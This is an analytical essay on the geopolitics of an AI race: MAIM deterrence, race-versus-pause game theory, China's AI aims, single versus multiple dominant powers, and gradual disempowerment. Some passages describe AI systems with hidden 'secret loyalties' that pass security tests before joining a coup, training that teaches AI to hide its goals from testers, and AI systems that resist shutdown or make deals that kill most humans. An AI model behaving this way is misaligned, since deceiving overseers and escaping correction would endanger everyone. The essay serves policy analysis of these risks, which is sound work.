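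The argument is that a state that builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project either way, and a state that expects them to do so has little reason to start. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version by the same three writers, applies this argument to each power. The United States and China might threaten cyberattacks on each other's data centres. Russia has little chance of getting superintelligence first, but it would have the same motive. Sabotage could give a country with no competitive AI industry some power over those that have one.

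The paper describes a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power supplies or the cooling of chips.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

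Most steps on this ladder aim to make the leader's project fail rather than to punish the leader afterwards, so the strategy is not much like nuclear deterrence, despite its name. If the steps work, the leader loses time and money, but not its cities. This makes the threat easier for rivals to carry out, but also easier for the leader to risk.

MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, roughly agree on what counts as dangerous, and are able to stop it. They must also understand one another's plans for escalation well enough that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and prepare more ways to disable AI projects by hacking.

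Critics doubt that rivals would notice in time. The paper replies that a bid for superintelligence would need enormous data centres and many employees, and so would be hard to hide from satellites and spies. This is convincing for a new, dedicated project. It is less convincing if a company starts an intelligence explosion in data centres it already uses to serve customers, because the buildings would look much the same from outside.

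Setting red lines is at least as difficult. The paper's main concern is an intelligence explosion, but laboratories automate their research gradually, so a rival would have to decide how much automation was too much. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and to use AI-assisted inspections to check compliance without revealing secrets. Such inspections might work, but agreeing on the limits and the inspections would already amount to much of a treaty.

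Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which is that the threat is not credible because neither country can hit the other's AI industry hard enough without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* disagrees, arguing that AI projects are fragile, that insiders and hackers can reach them almost anywhere, and that burying data centres would be slow and extremely expensive.

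If the leader spreads its chips over 50 equal sites and an attack disables 30 of them, a training run that would have taken six months will take 15 on the remaining chips. A rival that was three months behind could use the nine-month delay to take the lead. The victim would know this and would probably attack the rival's data centres in return. If both sides can keep doing such damage, neither gets far ahead, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. If the damage is small or one-sided, the threat mainly gives the weaker side a reason to strike early and the stronger side a reason to hide.

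The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and says that deterrence cannot stop the race. A government that believes the winner takes everything may consider losing its sovereignty worse than a nuclear war, in which case threats of destruction no longer restrain it. This follows if leaders rank the outcomes that way, but Cold War leaders also said they would rather be dead than conquered, and they avoided nuclear war anyway. A leader would also have to be nearly certain of defeat before accepting a war now to avoid a loss that might never come.

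*Superintelligence Strategy* considers a moratorium unrealistic because states could not easily check that others had stopped. It also rejects a national project to monopolise superintelligence, which it expects would provoke the attacks that MAIM describes. Mazarr prefers that the two powers restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning. These approaches are compatible. A country that can survive an AI-assisted attack has less reason to bomb a data centre when its intelligence reports are uncertain.

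For now, MAIM is probably a better description of a danger than a reliable way to avoid it. Governments can sabotage one another without adopting the doctrine. CNAS, for example, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

### The Manhattan Trap

If a bid for dominance invites attack, the usual reason for making one may be self-defeating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. The case for the United States to race depends on both, because a state has no reason to race for an advantage that does not exist or it does not know about.

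The same assumptions imply that China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. China might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to escape this danger. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence can do, which contradicts the second assumption. The project could stay secret, though Katzke and Futerman think it would be too large to hide. Or the rivals could expect to win the race, in which case it is close and the United States may lose.

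They make a similar argument about losing control of superintelligence. They take no position on how likely this is, but an AI that could defeat a superpower's armies could presumably defeat its owner's. The very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires would also leave little time to make the system safe. Even an obedient system would be dangerous at home, because American courts, voters and Congress could hardly check the power of whoever gave it orders, especially if the government had built it quickly and in secret. The race could therefore destroy American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

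This argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the more common view in Washington is that the United States should keep a general technological lead. The argument has less force against that view, which does not depend on a sudden, decisive breakthrough. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI will not enable a reliable first strike or a perfect defence, because a nuclear power can use decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect critical systems from networks. If he is right, countries have much less reason to race, but rivals also have less reason to attack the leader.

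The assumption that states seek only survival matters just as much. A state that cares only about its safety would give up the race if its rivals did, but one that wants supremacy would keep going because it would prefer winning alone to sharing power. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei presents this as a way to protect democracy, but Chinese planners would have trouble telling it apart from a plan for supremacy.

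An American official could also accept every danger on the list and still think the United States should keep racing because a Chinese victory would be worse. Katzke and Futerman's case for stopping therefore depends on an agreement that each side can verify. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical and closely mixed, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

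The disagreement is partly about what the inspectors are looking for. They could recognise a state project with its own giant data centre fairly easily, but would find it harder to recognise military use of an ordinary model. In 2026, companies that also sell AI to the public do the most advanced work, so the separation that Katzke and Futerman rely on does not exist yet. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and lucrative markets. Such standards could reduce suspicion about weapons, but would not by themselves stop a company from building superintelligence for civilian customers.

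### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, while many others call it a prisoner's dilemma. The two dilemmas differ in how each side ranks the possible results.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, both get −1. If only one builds, it gets +1 and the other gets −2. Each state gets more by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

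In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the AI it builds. If a state that builds alone gets −0.5 instead of +1, its best response to restraint is restraint. But a state that expects its rival to build will also build, because it gets −1 if it does and −2 if it doesn't. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. Verification can solve a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification must be combined with a penalty, because a state that is sure its rival will stop has an even better opportunity to cheat.

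In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the stable result. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse.

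Surprisingly, repeating the game makes the outcome worse. Repetition often helps in such games because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. But that works only if the cheat will still be vulnerable then, and a state that expects to gain a decisive weapon may think it won't be. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final version, where the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate as development continues, because the two countries then share a danger that neither can escape by winning.

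*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND paper, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. A country's payoff depends on whether it develops AGI first or adopts it later. When the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate out of fear of each other. The basic version of the game assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so cooperating means building it more carefully, and the countries have no option to stop.

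### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that option. In its game, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely receives 1 and its rival receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if coming second is just as good as winning. If someone loses control of superintelligence, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

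The model also includes the size of the frontrunner's lead and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and who can build it. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but pausing lowers a state's chance of winning. Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
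- In Trust, each will pause if the other does, but will race if the other races.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause.

A simplified case with made-up chances of winning shows how the worlds arise. Two equally strong states face a winner-takes-all contest, so W is 1 and a safe loser gets nothing. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether the winner raced.

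If the rival pauses, a state can expect 0.5 from pausing too, or 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C from racing. Pausing is better when C is greater than about 2. A moratorium is then in the state's own interest, provided it can count on its rival to pause.

If the rival races, a state that pauses has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.135C. It wins safely one time in ten, and otherwise shares the risk its rival creates. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is now better only when C is greater than about 22, because it hardly reduces the danger when the rival is still racing. The table shows a state's expected payoff for three values of C.

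| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.58 | −0.33 | Trust |
| 25 | 0.50 | −2.61 | −3.28 | −3.33 | Safe Harmony |

At a cost of 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both paused, but each gains by racing. At a cost of 5, they are in a trust dilemma, and verification could end the race. At 25, each pauses even if the other does not.

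If the loser keeps half of what the winner gets, the two thresholds fall from about 2 and 22 to about 0.5 and 10. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI can therefore make a pause easier to agree on, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about who can build superintelligence allows for a pause, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would be worthwhile.

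Subversion needs unequal states. Suppose the frontrunner wins 80% of the time if both states make the same choice, 99% if it races alone and 55% if it pauses while the laggard races. When C is 2, the frontrunner does better to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard then does better to race, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 45%. A responsible frontrunner can thus give its rival an opportunity by pausing. In this example, the problem disappears when C rises above about 2.7, because the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

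The model's weakest point is probably its assumption that a pause removes all risk. If the eventual winner after a mutual pause still had a 10% chance of losing control, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 2 to 7. The 15% figure is also uncertain. Roussel and his co-writers base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys included no question about how much a pause would change the odds. If the risk from racing were 1% instead of 15%, and a pause were perfectly safe, the lower threshold would be about 43.

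Much therefore depends on how governments see the danger, and the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. It argues that perceptions are changing, citing open letters by leading researchers and an American poll in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. These show public concern, but what matters is the value of C for the few people who decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a September 2026 slogan from President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he means this literally, he sees W as close to 1 and perhaps C as small.

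### Is speed or uncertainty the greater danger?

In all these models, a state gains speed by taking risks. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks a faster race could make the world safer, because the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, it could help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid accidental wars.

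Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, considers the speed itself dangerous. He writes in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers sometimes had months to test a new model, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also points out that the leading companies are years away from keeping out determined state hackers, so a dangerous model could be stolen.

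Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timelines. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and wants to shorten a long period of confusion. Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave very little time to write and enforce safety standards. Halving a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if the danger per month less than doubles, so Kreps would have to show that a faster race stays below that limit.

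Kreps makes this conditional on governments and companies being able to observe one another's progress through published tests, computing power and energy use. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. They are right to worry, because a laboratory that thinks it is about to win has good reason to stop publishing. Kreps also notes that a state that opens up may lose by it if its rival does not. If AGI has no clear arrival date, as CNAS thinks possible, the period of confusion may not end when she expects.

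In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combine both concerns. They warn that a rival could overtake the country that started the race, that the race could lead to war, and that everyone could lose control of AI. AI makes the balance of power hard to judge because nobody can count it like missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. As a result, two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. One might enter a crisis unaware that its rival's hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.

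Rendall and his co-writers also worry that faster warfare would tempt governments to let machines decide about nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure it could retaliate. A weaker state that feared a sudden attack might build something similar with AI. Several nations have given assurances that humans will stay in charge, but these don't help much if other nations give none. Rendall and his co-writers acknowledge that AGI could also monitor arms agreements or help states make commitments they cannot break. But those benefits would come only after the most dangerous stage of the race, so the case for proceeding carefully seems stronger than Kreps's case for speed, unless her condition about openness is met.

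### Is China racing for AGI?

Most of these arguments assume that China is racing for the same goal as the United States. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in one of its panels warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. Rendall and his co-writers conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

CNAS considered four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and found that none was enough on its own. It describes the approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, so it is unsafe to assume that China's current lack of interest will last.

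China's official documents mostly concern the use of AI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* translates a report of Xi's instructions, in which he cites China's data, complete industrial system and huge market as strengths and calls for "deep integration" of AI with industry. He wants AI to upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones. American Affairs reports that recent national documents such as the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan also mention embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, cars and other machines that learn from the physical world. But according to the journal, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

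Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The city of Beijing has published measures to promote it, but they offer fairly ordinary support for computing power, data, models and applications. A reader who sees only "AGI" in an English translation could mistake this industrial policy for a plan to build superhuman machines.

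Chinese companies are more ambitious than these documents suggest. The head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is pursuing AGI. By comparison, Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. China's government could support its most ambitious companies on a much larger scale, and nothing in Xi's instructions rules that out.

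CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University, takes the possibility of a Chinese drive toward AGI more seriously. It refers to "China's push toward AGI" and warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to follow Chinese research in enough detail. A lack of public plans is weak evidence against a secret programme, but stronger evidence against a mobilisation of China's whole economy for AGI, which would be difficult to hide.

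American policy may also have helped create the race it was meant to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Senior officials grew more concerned about AGI only afterwards. Chinese leaders who had little interest in AGI could reasonably infer from such controls that the Americans considered advanced AI decisive, and could begin to want it for that reason.

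China could respond forcefully to an American lead without wanting AGI itself, if it believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories might not spend hundreds of billions on a rival project, but it could still sabotage data centres, threaten war or demand a treaty. Evidence that China is not racing is therefore a good reason to doubt that the United States must hurry, but not to expect that China would let it win without interfering.

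## Would one dominant power be safer than several?

A government that expects its rivals to resist, perhaps by attacking its data centres, needs a good reason to seek sole control of advanced AI. The usual reason is that a rival might otherwise get it. Some writers go further and argue that the world would be safer with one dominant power than with several, provided that power is decent. They call an outcome unipolar if one state, company, group or AI system ends up in control, and multipolar if two or more independent powers keep advanced AI and none controls the others.

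### What one power could prevent

Bostrom argues for a singleton, a world order with one supreme decision-making agency, because independent powers may be unable to solve some shared problems. Arms races, for example, are very expensive even when they don't end in war, and no country can safely quit one on its own. A power without rivals could spend ten years making its AI safe, and the delay would be its only loss. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain loses its lead by pausing to repair an unsafe system.

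One power could also stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Suppose each developer of superintelligence has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident that ruins the whole world. With one developer, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without such an accident (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). With ten developers whose accidents are independent, the chance is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). These figures are invented, and a monopolist might be less careful than a company with critics and competitors. But if a single accident is enough to ruin the world, having fewer developers lowers the risk a lot.

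Bostrom also worries about the more distant future. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival groups race to colonise space and burn up resources that everyone could have shared. *The Future of Human Evolution* considers what would happen if competition favoured people or machines that expand quickly over those that live well. In that case, he thinks only a singleton could change the rules for everyone. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution works this way, so this is an argument for keeping the option of a singleton open.

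His argument about inequality is more relevant to how a singleton should form. A state or small group with a decisive lead might harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. A singleton created before anyone has such a lead could divide the benefits more equally. The argument therefore supports creating a singleton by agreement among the powers rather than through a race to become one.

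An AI inspectorate that nobody could defy would bring most of the safety benefits of a full singleton without creating one, though whoever took control of it could do a lot of harm.

### Rivals as a safeguard

Bostrom also gives the main argument against a singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." A state that adopts a ruinous economic system today may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them, import their technology or face reformers who want to copy them. Other states may even invade. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed could see that West Germans lived better. If East Germany had been the whole world, its people would have had nowhere to go and no other country to compare it with.

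A singleton could do lasting damage without being cruel. A world government founded in 1750 and able to suppress all dissent would probably have kept slavery legal, as it was in most of the world at the time. People today presumably hold some beliefs that their descendants would be ashamed of. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within its borders to reduce this danger, but that depends on the singleton being good.

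Having several powers also lets developers learn from failure. If one country's AI turns out to have bad goals and the others can contain it, developers everywhere can find out what went wrong and do better next time. Engineers have made most technologies safe this way, rarely on the first attempt. A single system that nobody can overrule has to be right from the start, or at least good enough to accept correction.

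Competition can improve safety. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so it has good reason to prevent crashes. But this works because other travelers survive to choose a different airline, and because a crash mostly harms the careless airline and its customers. A developer that loses control of a superintelligence might harm its competitors' customers as much as its own.

### How a few people could seize power

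Trusting the United States with sole control means trusting its courts, elections and army, not just whoever is president. AI could remove those checks. People who attempt a coup have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which a very small group, or one person, could do without such cooperation, even in an established democracy:

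- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few senior people keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until nobody can stop them.

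The danger is greatest where one organisation controls the leading system. If five companies have comparable AI, one of them might detect a secret loyalty in another's product, and a government can buy its military, police and administrative systems from different suppliers. Davidson and his colleagues recommend using different suppliers, auditing systems for secret loyalties, banning the use of AI to seize power, and giving more than one group access to the best systems. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* also suggests that having several projects would relieve much of the concern. If there is only one project, the outcome depends almost entirely on how well its governing institution works.

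As a reader commented under the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups*, people who plot such a coup also have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotters will have done the hardest part of its takeover. An attempt at rule by a small group therefore makes rule by AI more likely, so the two aren't simple alternatives.

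In practice, the question is often whether the United States and its allies should merge their AI projects into one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively suggests that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

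A merger might not bring the extra time for safety that people hope for. Forethought points out that it could provoke China into trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government justified the merger as the way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment might also become politically harder, even with a larger lead than before. The merger might not improve security either. One project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but China might also try harder to steal from it.

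Having several powers doesn't prevent coups, and it gives plotters more places to attempt one. A coup in one country would leave the others free, though that may not help people in the country where it happens. A balance between the United States and China would protect each government from the other, but it would not protect citizens from their own governments if both had AI police and AI soldiers. Some people object to a negotiated slowdown for this reason. They fear that a deal guaranteeing every government a share of the future would guarantee a share to some dictatorships too.

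### Losing influence without a takeover

With several powers, people might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his stories, companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than people can follow. Goods become very cheap, so regulators cannot show that consumers have suffered. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. By the time people realise that the companies no longer work for them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, eventually run out.

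Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more doesn't change. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there whoever is in front, and anyone who wanders off will try to rejoin it. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore make little difference, because a competitor would take its place.

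Shareholders need water and oxygen too, so if every company's AI did what its owners wanted, it is hard to see why all of these systems would let their owners die. Part of the explanation is that the AI systems in the story have learned to run productive businesses and don't really share their owners' goals. But owners could gradually lose control of even a faithful system. A board that insists on approving every big decision slows its company down, so it might tell the AI to ask less often. It might wish that other boards would not do the same, but have no way to reach an agreement with them. After enough such decisions, the board would be in charge only formally.

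*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could happen to whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because economies and governments depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, much less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' consent less than one funded by taxes on their wages.

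Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can write, spread and consume ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute form, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, since in one of their simplified projections wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

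"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that making each AI obey its designers is not enough to stop humans from gradually losing influence over society, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. Economic, cultural and political influence normally limit one another, but in this scenario those limits fail together because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion.

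*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is fair, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, revolts or new governments that halt the process, particularly in the early years, when states still need people to run them. But a crisis might also help someone seize power, so an interruption would not necessarily leave people better off.

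How much competition matters here depends on how much keeping people in charge slows economic growth. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. If one grows by 5% a year because it insists on human oversight and its rival grows by 8%, the rival's economy is twice as large after 25 years. Many governments would find that frightening. If oversight slows annual growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the difference after 25 years is just over 2%, which almost any country could accept.

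One dominant power could protect people from economic competition despite the higher cost, because it would have no rival to fear, but it is less clear whether it would want to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed taxes and soldiers. A government with an AI workforce and no rivals would need neither from its people, so their welfare would depend on its goodwill.

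### One aligned AI among ten

The case for several powers looks strongest when the AI systems themselves hold the power. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single superintelligence is in control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer having many, because people could form a coalition with the aligned AIs, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

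If each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten succeed or fail for the same reason, the probability is only 10%, the same as for one AI. If these two cases are equally likely, the probability is about 38%.

Developers could easily make the same mistakes, because they use similar methods and data, hire one another's staff, and train models to imitate those of their competitors. If a standard training method teaches AI to hide its goals from its testers, ten laboratories that use it could produce ten deceptive systems. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that shared failures are hard to notice because they look like agreement. A government that asks ten similar systems to check a plan may receive ten confident approvals and mistake them for independent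 opinions.

Even if the AIs are independent, one aligned AI out of ten may be too weak to protect anyone from the other nine. The table gives the chance that enough of the ten are aligned, depending on how many humanity needs.

| Aligned AIs needed | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs that share one fate, or a single AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 10% |
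| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 10% |

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and humanity needs at least three aligned AIs, ten independent ones are worse than one. A majority of the ten would almost never be aligned, while if all ten were either aligned or misaligned together, a majority would be aligned 10% of the time. Independence therefore helps only if one or two aligned AIs can protect people.

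When alignment is more likely, whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how much harm a single misaligned AI can do. Suppose each of ten independent AIs has a 90% chance of being aligned. If safety only requires a majority to be aligned, ten AIs are safer than one, because most of them will almost certainly be aligned. But if one misaligned AI can ruin everyone, all ten have to be aligned, which has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰), compared with 90% for a single AI. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy may therefore still prefer one power if they also think attack is much easier than defence.

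### Can defence keep up with attack?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model of attack and defence between two AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The outcome depends on how long the attack takes to prepare (A), how long the defence takes to prepare (D), and how far the second AI lags behind the first (L). The first AI wins if A is less than L + D. If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready after 25 days and survives. If the lag is two months, the defence is ready after about 70 days, which is too late.

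How long each AI takes to become powerful does not affect the result, as long as both take the same time. Slow, well-observed AI development is therefore not enough to preserve a balance if the final attack takes only days and the second AI is months behind.

The model leaves out the people an aligned AI is supposed to protect. An AI could secure its own data centres in days, but protecting eight billion people from an engineered virus would require vaccines, factories and time. The balance between attack and defence also depends on the kind of attack. A defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it before anyone uses it, though hospitals and power companies are often slow to install the fix.

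The AIs might also avoid fighting by making a deal, which the model rules out. A deal would be good for people only if somebody represented them in the negotiations. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two rival AIs make such a deal, and nearly everyone dies. Without a deal, people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars are likely enough, humanity might be safer with a single AI.

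The easier it is to attack, the stronger the argument for a single dominant power, because several powers would be in constant danger. But when attack is easy, the first AI or state able to attack can also make itself the only power, whether or not it deserves to be. If defence is easier than attack, others can contain a bad AI or a reckless state, so the world has much less need for a single power to keep it safe.

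### Can concentrated power be given back?

One power could end the race, make AI safe, and then share control with everyone else. Such a temporary monopoly would combine many of the advantages of both arrangements. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers this possible after a very fast intelligence explosion. The project that built AGI first could publish its models or hand them to political leaders, but only if it chose to. The world would depend more on that choice if progress were faster and more concentrated.

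The United States faced a milder version of this problem in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want to submit to inspection while the American monopoly lasted, and the two sides never agreed. The American offer may have been sincere, but the United States wanted to keep its monopoly until it felt safe. A leader in AI would probably want similar guarantees, and it might eventually be the only one able to judge whether they were good enough.

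Others can insist on the return of power only if they keep something the leader needs, such as a supply of chips, an army still made up of people, or a share of the keys that control the AI. That leverage would have to last until power had been returned, but a superintelligence might make all of these unnecessary within a few years.

Moving from several powers to one is easier than the reverse, since independent states can still agree to create a common authority later. That is a reason to avoid a monopoly while people are unsure which arrangement is safer. But states keep this option only as long as people run them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a gradual loss of human influence to become effectively irreversible too, and governments that had handed most of their decisions to AI might no longer be able to make such an agreement on their citizens' behalf.

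## What do games and exercises show?

Much of the argument about a race for AI rests on guesses about how people would behave. A modeller can assume that a losing state attacks whenever attacking has the higher expected payoff, but in a real crisis a few officials would decide, with incomplete reports and little time. Strategists have long tried to learn how such officials might behave by assigning people roles in an imagined crisis and recording what they do. Some of these methods date from the early Cold War, when planners also had to prepare for something that had never happened.

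### Kahn, Solarium and Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote about how a nuclear war might start, unfold and end when many people thought the subject too terrible to analyse. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he listed possible results for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He wanted to show that these outcomes, though all dreadful, were different enough for preparation to matter. He hoped to influence the decision whether to build fallout shelters, among others. The Kennedy administration began a modest shelter programme in 1961, but the country never built the system Kahn wanted. Nobody could check his seemingly exact recovery times, because no country had ever had to recover from such a war.

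In 1953, four years after the American atomic monopoly ended, President Eisenhower used Project Solarium to compare strategies rather than possible futures. He had inherited a policy of containing Soviet power, but many in his party wanted to push that power back. Three teams of officers, diplomats and other experts each spent several weeks making the best case for one strategy. George Kennan, who had done the most to devise containment, led the team that defended it. The second team argued for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. The third argued for winning back territory through political, economic and covert pressure.

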